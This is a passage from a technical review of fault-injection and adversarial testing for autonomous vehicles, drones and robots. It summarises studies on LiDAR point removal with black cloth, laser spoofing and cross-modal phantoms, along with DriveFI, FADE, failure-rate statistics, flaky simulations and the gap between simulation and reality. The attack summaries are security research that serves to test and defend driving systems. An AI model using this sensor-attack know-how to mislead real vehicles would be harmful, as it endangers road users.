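- **Dataset:** They deleted the chosen regions from recordings made with a 64-layer LiDAR. For GeoTransformer, the most robust of the networks, the average position error between scans rose from 0.07 to as much as 0.68 metres.
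- **Driving software:** They deleted six regions from 128-layer scans used by Autoware, which aligns scans without a neural network. The position error reached 0.28 metres and then 0.5 metres, before satellite positioning gradually brought the estimate back.
- **Road test:** They hung up the cloth and drove past with a 16-layer LiDAR, assuming that no satellite signal was available. For one pair of scans, GeoTransformer's error was 0.13 metres on a drive without the cloth and 5.95 metres on a drive with it.

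The error grew each time, but the increase ranged from centimetres to almost six metres. Lao and colleagues also chose the location for the road test because hiding features there caused large errors. An attacker could reasonably do the same, so the result shows that the attack can work, but not how often a vehicle would encounter such a place. One of the other networks, HRegNet, already produced a badly distorted path on the 16-layer data before anyone hung up the cloth.

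These studies conflict less than they appear to. Lao and colleagues tested only removal, so they had no ranking of attack types that could reverse between simulation and reality. *SLAMSpoof* also found that the error grows in both. Cloth is also easier to simulate than a laser. It absorbs light whenever the LiDAR scans it, so deleting the hidden points comes close to the physical effect, whereas a laser has to produce each false point at the right instant.

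The sensor probably contributed to the indoor success of *D-SLAMSpoof*. If the laser could again fill 8 to 10 layers, it would cover at least half of a 16-layer scan but less than a third of a 32-layer one. The moving wall was also a stronger attack than the fixed one. The sensor, the surroundings and the attack all changed between the two studies, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

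Both laser studies used older sensors. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) classes the two models as first-generation LiDARs, from 2016 and 2017. Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, and Nagata and colleagues accept that *D-SLAMSpoof* may work less well against these.

### Testing the defences

Tests of this kind of protection need the real sensor, because a program that edits finished scans bypasses the step in which the LiDAR checks its pulses. The simulated adversary should also know about the defence, because a test with only the original attack would make a weak defence look strong. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), adapted versions of the removal attack still work against LiDARs that use timing patterns. The chip in that paper is designed for an attacker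 who may know how the defence works but cannot predict the random settings used for each pulse.

Another approach is to compare sensors that are hard to deceive at the same time. *SLAMSpoof* suggested combining LiDAR with inertial data, but two of the three programs in *D-SLAMSpoof* already did this and still failed. *D-SLAMSpoof* then added a separate check that compares the movement estimated from LiDAR with the movement measured by the inertial sensors. If the two differ too much, the vehicle stops using the LiDAR position and relies on inertial data until the attack ends.

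In simulation, 96 percent of this check's alarms were correct, and it caught 97 percent of the attacks' effects. Nagata and colleagues tuned it on one course and tested it on others, but they note that its settings are hard to choose when the route is unknown. Inertial errors grow quickly, as the earlier drone calculations showed, so a rig should vary the length of the attack and measure how far the vehicle strays after the alarm.

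Cameras can provide a different check. Lao and colleagues propose looking for places where the camera shows an object but the LiDAR returns few or no points, as with black cloth. Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera, which showed the mirror that hid the cone as a cool rectangle against the warm road and did not show the phantom car. On a hot day, the mirror and the road might have nearly the same temperature.

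An attacker might also deceive the camera and LiDAR in the same way. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) inserted a false object into camera images and a matching cluster of points into LiDAR scans, which defeated software that relied on the two sensors agreeing. Because Khan added both directly to the data, the test reveals a weakness in the software but does not show whether anyone could keep two physical deceptions aligned on a moving car.

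Few attack studies include these cross-checks. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against systems that combine several sensors. Other parts of the software can also stop an attack, which a rig that tests only the detector would miss. For example, Apollo may not predict the path of an object that is hardly moving, so an attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car may never affect the planner.

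Testers also have to run the defence on the same rig without an attack, because healthy sensors often disagree. At night, a camera may miss a pedestrian whom the LiDAR detects clearly, and a simple cross-check would dismiss the pedestrian as a phantom. Yahia and colleagues give the example of a reflective road sign that is conspicuous to a camera but returns few LiDAR points. Timing can also cause disagreement. If the camera image is 100 milliseconds older than the LiDAR scan, a car crossing at 15 metres per second appears in two places 1.5 metres apart. Testers can produce all these cases with the fog, mud, delay and misalignment faults they already use, and count the false alarms.

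Even a small false-alarm rate matters because attacks are rare. If half of the one-second intervals in a test contained an attack, a check with the scores reported in *D-SLAMSpoof* would raise a false alarm in about 4 percent of the normal intervals. At that rate, on a road with one attacked second in 10,000, it would raise about 400 false alarms for each real one. A van that slowed down at every alarm would do so about every 25 seconds. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but a slowly drifting satellite position could go unnoticed for longer.

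## Choosing which faults to inject and judging the outcome

The fault models described so far allow far more test runs than any laboratory can carry out. A modest plan for the van's right turn might include 24 kinds of sensor fault, four severity levels, 60 start times one second apart and 100 variations of the traffic, for a total of 576,000 runs. At the 12 minutes per run that Yuan and Kurdahi assume, one rig would need 13 years. A hundred rigs could finish in seven weeks, but these runs cover only faults that occur alone. With two different faults in each run, each with its own severity and start time, the total rises to about 1.6 billion runs, or 36,000 years on one rig. A software update could also make completed results out of date.

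Tests run entirely in simulation can also be slow. The CARLA scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each on average, and the longest took over two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. Testers therefore run a sample of the possible tests, either drawn at random or chosen by a program that searches for failures.

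### Random sampling

In random sampling, a computer draws the fault, severity, start time and scenario for each run. The share of failed runs estimates the probability of failure in service if each combination is drawn as often as it occurs there. If all combinations are equally likely to be drawn, the share applies only to that artificial mix of test conditions.

Most random faults occur at harmless moments, which is why the 5,000 random injections by Jha and colleagues produced no hazards. In further campaigns, they kept a fault active for 10 to 100 consecutive frames, and a few runs became dangerous. In one, the throttle stayed at its maximum for 30 frames, and Baidu's Apollo did not have enough time to stop.

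Random runs can be informative even without a crash. For each fault, the team counted how often the car came closer to an obstacle, or strayed further from the lane centre, than in any run without a fault. For Apollo, this happened in 46 percent of runs with a wrong steering angle, 43 percent with wrong lane data and 7 percent with a wrong throttle value. Wrong lane data affected NVIDIA's system less, partly because it has a separate network that detects free road space.

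### DriveFI: predicting which faults are dangerous

Jha and colleagues wrote DriveFI in 2019 to find single faults that cause a hazard, without simulating every possible fault. Each fault corrupts one value in the driving software for one frame, for example by setting the brake command to zero or deleting an obstacle. Any of 41 such faults can be injected in any of a drive's 2,400 frames, which gives 98,400 candidates. Simulating them all, at nine minutes each, would take 615 days.

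DriveFI uses a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows, with a probability rule for how each variable depends on those that point to it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the drive without a fault and record the variables in every frame.
2. Train the network on undisturbed runs and on runs with random faults. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software and from one frame to the next.
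3. For each frame and fault, set the affected variable to its wrong value and cut the arrows leading into it, because the fault now determines that value. Then calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle in the next frame.
4. From these, calculate the distance the car needs for an emergency stop and subtract it from the free distance. If this margin is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it, list the fault as critical.
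5. Simulate every listed fault to see whether it really causes a hazard.

For three drives with Apollo, DriveFI listed 561 critical faults in less than four hours. Simulating them took about 54 hours, and 460 of them (82 percent) caused a hazard, nearly always a collision involving a pedestrian. The critical faults fell in only 68 of the 7,200 frames, typically when Apollo first registered a pedestrian, when it began to brake, or in bends with no car ahead to follow. One drive, in which all other vehicles stayed in another lane, had no critical faults.

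The reported speed-up of 3,690 times comes from dividing 615 days, the simulation time for one drive, by four hours, the prediction time for three drives. It also leaves out the 54 hours of checking. If both times cover three drives and the checking is included, the speed-up is about 760 times, before counting the training runs.

The 460 hazards are about one in 640 of all the candidates for the three drives, so 5,000 random draws from the same list should have produced about eight. The random runs produced none, probably because many of them drew from other lists. For example, 2,400 of the runs flipped bits in a graphics chip running NVIDIA's software.

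Nobody simulated all the faults that DriveFI predicted to be harmless, so the number of harmful faults it missed is unknown. It predicts only one frame ahead and ignores skidding, so it could miss a fault whose harm builds up over several seconds. It also needs access to the driving software's internal variables, which an end-to-end system may not offer.

### FADE: searching by mutation

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of altered inputs. In guided fuzzing, the most promising inputs from one round serve as the parents of the next. FADE, the tool presented in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, searches in this way through the settings of 16 camera and 8 LiDAR faults, such as the angle of a knocked sensor. For each fault, it works through 100 traffic scenarios:

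1. Run Apollo without a fault. Continue with the scenario only if Apollo breaks no safety rule.
2. Draw four random settings of the fault and run the same scenario with each.
3. Score each run by how much closer in time it came to a collision than the reference run, and by how far its path departed from the reference path.
4. Keep the four best settings. Make new ones by exchanging values between them and by changing single values at random.
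5. Repeat until the best four stay the same for three rounds.

A violation means colliding, obstructing another road user, speeding, running a red light, or failing to reach the destination. FADE attributes a violation in a scenario to the fault only if more than five of its settings led to violations. The counts in the table are averages over ten repetitions of the experiment, apparently out of 100 scenarios.

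| Camera fault | Violations | LiDAR fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Changed angle | 95.0 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Rain or snow on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Changed angle | 0.6 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Noise from a faulty circuit | 51.0 |

Apollo measures distance mainly with LiDAR, which can compensate for a tilted camera, but not vice versa. Some camera faults mattered only in special situations. At traffic lights, a reddish tint made Apollo mistake green for red, and a yellowish tint made it mistake yellow for green.

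The FADE team also tested the same number of settings chosen at random. These runs still exposed every harmful type of LiDAR fault, though with fewer violations for each. They missed some of the harmful camera faults. The search helped most with faults that do harm only in a narrow range of settings.

The figure of 95 means that the search found at least six harmful settings in about 95 scenarios, not that 95 percent of LiDAR knocks are dangerous. A wider range of permitted angles would have made such settings easier to find.

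Crash counts from a search can mislead in other ways too. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which other vehicles had caused 151 of the 192 crashes found by one search tool. Another tool produced 52 crashes that involved only four distinct situations. FADE's reference run removes crashes that would have happened anyway, but the six harmful settings in a scenario may still be nearly identical.

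### Distance and time

A collision is the clearest sign of failure, but collisions are rare, and counting only collisions would overlook a run in which the car misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres. Jha and colleagues therefore called a run hazardous if the car came within 1 metre of the nearest object in its path or moved 0.8 metres from the lane centre. They made 50 reference runs per scenario to establish what was normal. In one scenario, the median of Apollo's smallest distance to an object in its path was 11.19 metres in the reference runs and 0.32 metres with the faults that DriveFI selected.

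A fixed distance limit doesn't account for speed, and passing a parked car at 1 metre is normal at walking pace. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, does. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second from 20 metres away has two seconds left, and so does a car at 20 metres per second from 40 metres away. But if both brake at 5 metres per second squared, the slower car stops after 10 metres, with 10 to spare, and the faster one needs all 40. Testers can instead calculate the braking needed to avoid the crash, which is 2.5 metres per second squared for the slower car and 5 for the faster one.

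FADE's version of time to collision has an extra term, the difference in speed divided by the difference in acceleration. As printed, this term becomes very large when both vehicles travel at nearly constant speeds, so the search could miss a steady approach to a collision.

For crossing traffic, Li and colleagues list another measure, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. If a cyclist clears the van's path half a second before the van arrives, the margin is very small, even though the two may never have been on a direct collision course.

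### Noticing the fault and stopping safely

A tester should also measure how long the machine takes to detect the fault, starting from the first faulty reading it receives. Suppose the van is travelling at 5 metres per second when its camera fails 12 metres from a pedestrian. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 2.5 metres, so the van can travel another 9.5 metres, or 1.9 seconds, before it has to brake. A monitor that raises an alarm after ten missing frames takes one second. A monitor that waits for 20 takes two seconds, which is too late, even though it detects every camera failure.

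After detecting the fault, the machine may slow down, continue with its other sensors or stop. Nascimento and colleagues ended a run when the car crossed the intersection, caused a collision or halted indefinitely. Whether a halt is safe depends on where it happens. For a van, stopping at the kerb with its hazard lights on is a good response, but stopping in the middle of the junction may cause a crash. For a drone, a safe stop could be a controlled landing away from people, and for a robot arm it could mean holding still without dropping its load.

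FADE counts every failure to arrive as a violation. If Apollo detected the shifted LiDAR and parked, FADE would put that run in the same total as a collision. The published totals don't separate the four types of violation, so some of the 95 violations may be sensible stops. Counting only crashes, however, would give a perfect score to a car that never moves. Reporting crashes, unsafe stops, safe stops and completed trips separately avoids both problems.

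A tested car can also pass a run by luck. Li and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a merge at the same constant speed. Suppose they can collide only within 5 metres of the merge point. If their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, they can't collide, however carelessly the tested car drives. A fault injected into such a run will almost always look harmless. Li and colleagues recommend scenarios in which the tested car fails unless it changes its speed.

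### Faults that never take effect

Some planned faults never happen. A fault set to begin when the steering angle passes ten degrees won't start if the van stops before the turn. Others start but change nothing, as when an image freezes while the van and everything around it are standing still.

The crash rate depends on whether testers count runs in which the fault never started. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 runs, the fault starts in 600 of them, and 30 of those end in a crash. The crash rate is 3 percent of all runs but 5 percent of runs with the fault. Testers need the 5 percent figure to estimate the harm from a fault. The 600 should include runs in which the fault started but the driving system masked it, because masking is part of how the system tolerates faults.

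Nascimento and colleagues discarded runs in which the simulator crashed and repeated them until they had the planned number. That is reasonable for a simulator error, but if the driving software crashes after the injection, the crash is a result and has to stay in the data.

### When the same test gives different results

A simulator can give different results for the same test even when nobody injects a fault. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA between runs with identical starting conditions. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), the physics calculations, the rendering and programs running in parallel can all contribute.

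Software engineers call such tests flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found a share of only 1 to 5 percent, depending on the definition of a failed test. Lambertenghi and colleagues treat flakiness as separate from the reality gap, since a simulator can give the same result every time and still not match the real world.

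Flakiness can make a harmless fault look dangerous. Suppose a scenario fails 5 percent of the time without any fault. A single reference run will usually pass, and FADE would then attribute every later failure to the fault. If the search tried 100 settings of a harmless fault, the chance of more than five failures would be about 38 percent. This probably happened rarely in FADE's results, because mist on the lens led to violations in only 0.2 scenarios out of 100, and frequent random failures would have raised that number too.

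The remedy is to repeat both the faulty run and the reference run. If the van fails 2 of 20 reference runs and 5 of 20 runs with the fault, the difference could easily be due to chance, since two equally safe conditions would differ at least that much about 40 percent of the time. If it fails 20 of 200 reference runs and 50 of 200 runs with the fault, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

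*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in two simulators and trusting the results more when they agree. Some teams discard flaky tests, which is risky for fault injection. A scenario may give mixed results because the van barely stops in time and tiny differences decide the outcome. This exposes a weak spot, and the tester should report how often the test fails.

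### From test runs to a failure rate

If a tester injects a fault in 300 independent random runs and none of them fails, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where p is the true failure probability. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is 0.00994, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 1 percent. For n runs without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. Showing that the probability is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million, or 68 years on one rig at 12 minutes per run.

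The runs have to be independent. If the tester repeats ten scenarios 30 times each and the scenario almost entirely determines the outcome, the 300 runs provide little more information than ten runs would. The upper limit is then about 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

Runs chosen by a search don't allow such an estimate, because each round depends on the one before and the program deliberately looks for failures. A search that finds nothing doesn't give a limit either. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) makes this point about 300 hours of software fuzzing without a discovery. Fuzzing doesn't provide the two independent samples that ecologists need when they estimate the number of fish in a lake by counting those caught both times.

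Testers can concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate a real crash rate if they know how much more often those conditions occur in the test than in reality. This is importance sampling, which Li and colleagues describe as reweighting each result by the ratio of its real frequency to its frequency in the test. Suppose glare affects 1 percent of real turns but half of 1,000 test runs. Each glare run gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If 50 of the glare runs crash and none of the others do, the estimated crash probability is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1 percent, although 5 percent of the test runs crashed. The ordinary runs still matter, because even 500 without a crash can't rule out a crash probability of up to 0.6 percent in ordinary turns. FADE's results can't be reweighted this way because nobody knows how likely its search was to arrive at each setting.

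Fault injection measures the harm that follows a fault. To get a crash rate, the tester also needs to know how often the fault occurs. If it occurs once per 10,000 hours and 5 percent of occurrences lead to a crash, the crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.05 per hour, or 5 crashes per million hours.

Both numbers are uncertain. If the 5 percent comes from 5 crashes in 100 runs, the true value could plausibly lie between 1.6 and 11.3 percent, which gives 1.6 to 11.3 crashes per million hours. The fault rate has to come from repair records or component tests, and a tenfold error in it changes the estimated crash rate tenfold. The test conditions must also match those in which the fault occurs. If the van's camera plug mostly works loose on rough roads, test runs on smooth roads may give the wrong percentage.

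Using DriveFI's 82 percent in this calculation would overstate the crash rate by a factor of about 500, even if every candidate were equally likely in service. Only 0.16 percent of all the candidates for the three drives were confirmed hazards.

### Can anyone say that the tests cover enough?

All these rates depend on the list of faults and scenarios from which the runs come. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the 2007 Turing Award, argues that nobody can show that such a list is sufficient. In an October 2026 interview with Xiao Yisi (肖逸思, 2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, he said that one company's claim of more than ten billion simulated miles without an accident means little without a link to real driving and details of the weather, roads and vehicle. More fundamentally, engineers have coverage criteria for ordinary software but none for automated driving, so they have no scientific basis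 for declaring a robotaxi safe. Sifakis advises a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis, so he is not arguing against the technology itself.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that test coverage, which lets one test stand for many, works only if the system behaves consistently. A car that passes a hard test should also pass an easier version, and if a test starts halfway through a manoeuvre that succeeded before, the car should continue it in the same way. They tested eight open driving systems without injecting any faults, and most were inconsistent. Apollo passed some difficult lane changes, but in 3.9 percent of the tests it crashed or broke a rule in an easier situation. All four end-to-end systems had similar failures. LMDrive, for example, merged in front of a car 35 metres from the merge point but waited when a second car followed 10 metres behind the first, which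 should have made no difference.

Sensor faults can be just as inconsistent. Autoware completed every run with a silent gyroscope and none with a very noisy one, so a tester who tried only total loss, assuming it was the worst case, would have missed the failures. Likewise, a system that passes a test with severe mud may still fail one with mild mud.

Engineers don't need to test every situation if they can estimate the risk that remains. Random sampling works even if the driving system behaves inconsistently, because any inconsistency affects the measured failure rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes how to use driving data to estimate how often a vehicle meets each situation, and then simulate the vehicle's response.

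Testers can also estimate the chance that another run will reveal a new type of failure. *STADS* (2018) does this for software testing with the Good–Turing estimator, a method from ecology. If four of the failure types found in 1,000 random runs appeared exactly once, the chance that the next run reveals a new type is about 4 in 1,000. *WM-Cov* (2026) uses similar ideas to decide when to stop testing, which is when recent runs add little coverage and few new failure types and the uncertainty in the failure rate is small. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) first covers each region of the scenario space, then adds runs in the riskier regions until the estimates are precise enough.

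This reply gives testers a defensible failure rate for a stated set of conditions, which a mileage total can't, but it doesn't supply the criterion that Sifakis asks for. The practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found it hard to define coverage targets, even when they selected scenarios from real driving data. The Good–Turing estimate also covers only failures that the test generator can produce. If the generator's fault list omits condensation behind a cracked lens, the estimated chance of discovering a new failure can fall almost to zero while that fault remains untested.

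## How far simulated results hold on a real machine

A failure rate from simulated tests describes the simulated machine. Suppose a simulated van stops in time in 970 of 1,000 turns with mud on its camera. Another 10,000 runs would make the 97 percent estimate more precise, but the real van might stop in only 80 percent of such turns if the simulated mud, camera or brakes differ from the real ones.

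Lambertenghi and colleagues, who tested a model car in four environments in Munich in 2025, divide this reality gap into three parts. The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. The actuation gap is the difference in how the simulated and real vehicles respond to the same commands. Together they produce the behaviour gap, in which the vehicle takes different paths in the two settings or crashes in only one of them.

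In their 2026 survey of research on the gap between simulation and reality, Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways the gap can mislead testers. If conditions in the simulator are easier than in reality, tests miss real failures and create false confidence. If the simulator produces failures that don't happen in reality, engineers waste time on false alarms. False confidence is usually the more serious error, because it can put an unsafe van on the road.

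Fault injection adds another source of error, since the fault is often simulated too. But testers compare each faulty run with a reference run without the fault, so they may still be able to measure how much the fault adds to the risk even if the simulator makes every drive slightly too easy. This comparison doesn't work if the simulated vehicle already fails in the reference run.

### One model car in four environments

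The Munich car had a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 metres. It drove round an indoor track about 4 metres across, with seven bends. In the easier scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections, where they came into view early. In the harder one, the first obstacle stood on a bend and the second just after it.

The team tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network trained on about 180,000 images based on 50 real laps. The modular system grouped the points from the depth sensor into obstacles and planned a path round them. In the physical runs, it took the car's position from motion-capture cameras accurate to less than a millimetre, so the experiment couldn't reveal localization errors.

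In both ViL and mixed reality, the real car drove while a virtual copy followed its tracked position. The simulator supplied all the sensor data in ViL but only the virtual obstacles in mixed reality, where a program merged them with the live data. For the camera, each rendered pixel had a transparency value α between 0 (invisible) and 1 (solid). The program calculated the merged pixel as

α × virtual pixel + (1 − α) × real pixel.

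A solid virtual obstacle therefore replaced part of the real camera image and left the rest unchanged. The depth merge kept the nearer reading at each pixel, so a real chair 0.8 metres away would hide a virtual box at 1.2 metres. But in the camera image the box would cover the chair, because the colour formula doesn't include distance.

The team checked the alignment by drawing boxes round real obstacles and their virtual versions and measuring how much the boxes overlapped. The overlap for a single obstacle was between 0.68 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.29 for two obstacles side by side at 1.6 metres, probably because of lens distortion near the edges of the picture.

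The Munich team injected no faults, but testers who do so in mixed reality should alter the data after the program has merged in the virtual objects. If the injector freezes the camera image before the merge, a virtual pedestrian keeps walking across a motionless street. If real mud covers part of the lens, the program draws virtual objects on top of the mud, so a pedestrian who should be hidden remains visible. The tester then also needs a mask that hides virtual objects behind the dirty area.

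### Failures in each environment

The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or a lane departure. The second room was larger, with unfamiliar scenery, thinner lane lines and no centre line. The team did not run ViL there.

| Scenario | System | Real | SiL | ViL | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easier | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
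| Harder | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder | Modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Second room | End-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Second room | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

In the harder scenario, SiL understated the modular system's failures and overstated the end-to-end system's. In the second room, the end-to-end system instead failed in every real run and in no simulated run. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator's static scenery hid the change of surroundings. A fixed safety margin could not have corrected the simulated results for the end-to-end system, because the simulator overstated its failures in one room and understated them in the other.

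The totals also don't show where or when the failures happened. The modular system failed twice in ViL and four times in the real runs, but in ViL the car hit a different obstacle and left its lane in a different part of the track. In mixed reality, the collisions happened in the same place as in the real runs, and only the lane departures differed slightly in position and timing.

### Perception or actuation

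To find out why the modular system failed in reality, the team ran an ablation, a test that removes or replaces one part of a system. They bypassed the perception software and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, as did the simulated one. The gap between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

The main problem was probably in the real depth data or in how the perception software handled them. Accurate obstacle positions prevented the failures, so poor steering alone probably did not cause them. The planner also succeeded in SiL when it relied on simulated depth data. The team reports that the system detected obstacles too late.

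The ablation does not completely rule out actuation as a factor. A planner that knows an obstacle's position early can leave more space around it, so a steering error that would matter after a late detection may not matter. The modular system also failed twice in ViL, which used the same kind of rendered depth data as SiL but a real car. Those failures may be due to the real car's movement or to chance.

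Given the same steering commands, the simulated car turned with an average radius of 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. ViL removed almost all of this error, as expected, because it uses the real car.

Mixed-reality images of obstacles scored 0.93 for similarity to real images, compared with 0.21 for fully simulated ones, but most of the pixels in a mixed-reality image come from the real camera. The driving results are better evidence that this similarity matters.

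The number of runs is small. If the modular system had the same failure rate in SiL and in reality, a difference at least as large as the observed one (0 of 8 against 4 of 8) would still occur about 8 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.08 in a two-sided Fisher test). The end-to-end system's difference, 5 of 5 against 0 of 5, is much harder to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.008). The modular system failed in 4 of 8 runs in both mixed reality and reality, but this is only weak evidence of equal failure rates, because each result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16 to 84 percent. These calculations are approximate because the team repeated the real runs until at least four had succeeded, instead of fixing the number in advance.

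The ablation and the crash locations make the perception explanation more convincing than the p-value of 0.08 alone would. But all the evidence comes from one small car indoors, and Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that their simple tracks and imperfect graphics may have enlarged the gap. They expect similar problems, though of a different size, with full-size vehicles and better simulators. All the sensors were working properly, so the experiment can't show whether a fault would widen the gap.

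Other machines may have a different main source of error. In fault diagnosis for drones, *DDCNN* (2023) attributes the gap between simulation and reality mainly to differences in the airframe, such as mounting errors and noise, rather than to what the sensors observe.

### The same fault in simulation and on a physical machine

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) applied the same 60 camera disturbances to a simulated and a physical rover. A neural network steered the rover along a track marked with tape. Each disturbance added random noise to up to ten small circular patches, which together covered less than 10 percent of the image. A search program chose the patches for their effect on the steering, so they represent a bad case more than an ordinary sensor fault.

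Half of the 60 disturbances had made the simulated rover leave the track. The team tested all 60 disturbances once each on the real rover and compared each result with two simulated runs, which gave 120 comparisons.

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on it | 28 | 31 |

The real rover failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons in which the simulated rover failed. Success in simulation was a much less reliable guide, because the real rover failed in 28 of the 59 comparisons (47 percent) in which the simulated rover succeeded. Disturbances that caused quick failures in simulation also tended to do so on the real rover, with a correlation of 0.62 between the failure times.

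The simulator detected 67 percent of the real failures, but this figure depends on the team's selection of disturbances, half of which made the simulated rover fail and half of which did not. In a typical search, 70 percent of the disturbances made the simulated rover fail. With that mix and the same error rates, the simulator would have detected about 82 percent of the real failures. It would have detected a much smaller share in a campaign of mostly mild disturbances.

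The difference in tracks may explain some of the 28 missed failures. The simulated rover drove round a large oval with long straights, while the real one drove on a U-shaped track with tighter turns. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) found that the shape of the course can greatly affect how simulated robots recover after losing the line they are following. On a course with narrow turns, 53 percent of recoveries needed only a turn on the spot, compared with 10 percent on a smoother oval.

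The definition of failure also differed. The simulated rover failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the road. The real rover failed only when both front wheels had crossed the line and the line had disappeared from the camera image. Each disturbance was tested only once on the real rover, so the results don't show how consistently it failed.

Field tests of small drones also gave mixed results. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that four of six problems found in simulation also occurred in real flights. The other two, which involved the geofence (a virtual flight boundary) and the failsafe, did not. Errors in simulating the failsafe could matter a great deal in fault injection, because the failsafe's reaction time may determine whether a drone lands or crashes after a gyroscope fault. The field tests started from failures in simulation,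 so they could reveal false alarms but not failures that the simulation missed. To find those, testers would also have to fly cases that had gone well in simulation.

The drone dataset *RflyMAD* includes a closely matched motor fault in SiL, HiL and real flight, in which the thrust of one motor on a hovering drone drops from 100 to 85 percent. *RflyMAD* uses 600 samples from each setting, half of them with the fault, to test how well fault-diagnosis software transfers from simulated to real data. Such software might recognise a weak motor from simulated examples even if the simulator incorrectly predicts whether the drone would crash.

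Physical faults are hard to match to simulated ones. They may be weaker, as with the LiDAR attacks whose ranking reversed on a real vehicle, and their start is hard to time. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* gives exact start times for 119 simulated faults but notes that nobody can measure the start as precisely on physical hardware. An injector that alters messages on a real machine can record the start time exactly, but it bypasses the sensor.

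*EAST* (2026) describes fault injection in six simulated robot-arm tasks and leaves physical tests to future work. It warns that contact forces, sensing, controller timing and the consequences of a failure can differ on real hardware.

### Synthetic and natural faults on a full-size car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h. They call this vehicle-in-the-loop testing, although no simulator supplied the scene. They first applied 72 kinds of camera and LiDAR disturbance to recorded data. On the street, they used those that the car's computer could apply quickly enough.

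Results on the recordings predicted the driving results poorly. For the end-to-end camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on the recordings and failure rate on the street was 0.56. None of the five settings with the largest steering errors were among the five with the highest failure rates.

For the modular LiDAR system, randomly thinning the point cloud removed about a quarter of the detections on the recordings, yet the car completed its route even at the highest severity. Impulse noise removed less than 4 percent of detections, but the car failed at all three severities. During the LiDAR drives, other vehicles briefly disappeared from the list of detected objects, which may disrupt a planner even when the average number of detections hardly changes.

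The Passat tests also allow a rough comparison of synthetic and natural faults. The end-to-end system completed its route with synthetic raindrops at the highest severity but failed in all three runs with real raindrops. The conditions differed because the real runs covered a longer route and the road may have been wet. In separate runs, a wet road alone led to failures in two of three attempts. Still, a tester who relied on the synthetic raindrops would have been overconfident in the system. Results for glare were more consistent, as the system failed at the three highest synthetic severities and in all three runs in real sunlight.

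Synthetic faults can be useful for training even when they are unrealistic. After the team retrained the network with altered copies of its images, the network completed all 12 runs with mud, raindrops, glare or a wet road, compared with only one of 12 before. This doesn't show that synthetic faults can predict real failure rates.

Using the same fault model in simulation and on the road can also be impractical. Two detailed LiDAR snow models took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per scan, while the car needed each scan within 0.2 seconds. The team therefore wrote a faster rule that keeps a point at distance d with probability exp(−αd), where α sets the severity, and adds some false points near the car. For fog, the fast rule removed an average of 23 percent of detections on the recordings, compared with 12 and 5 percent for two detailed models. Testing with a detailed fog model in simulation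 and the fast rule on the road would therefore compare two different faults.

### What 235 studies compared

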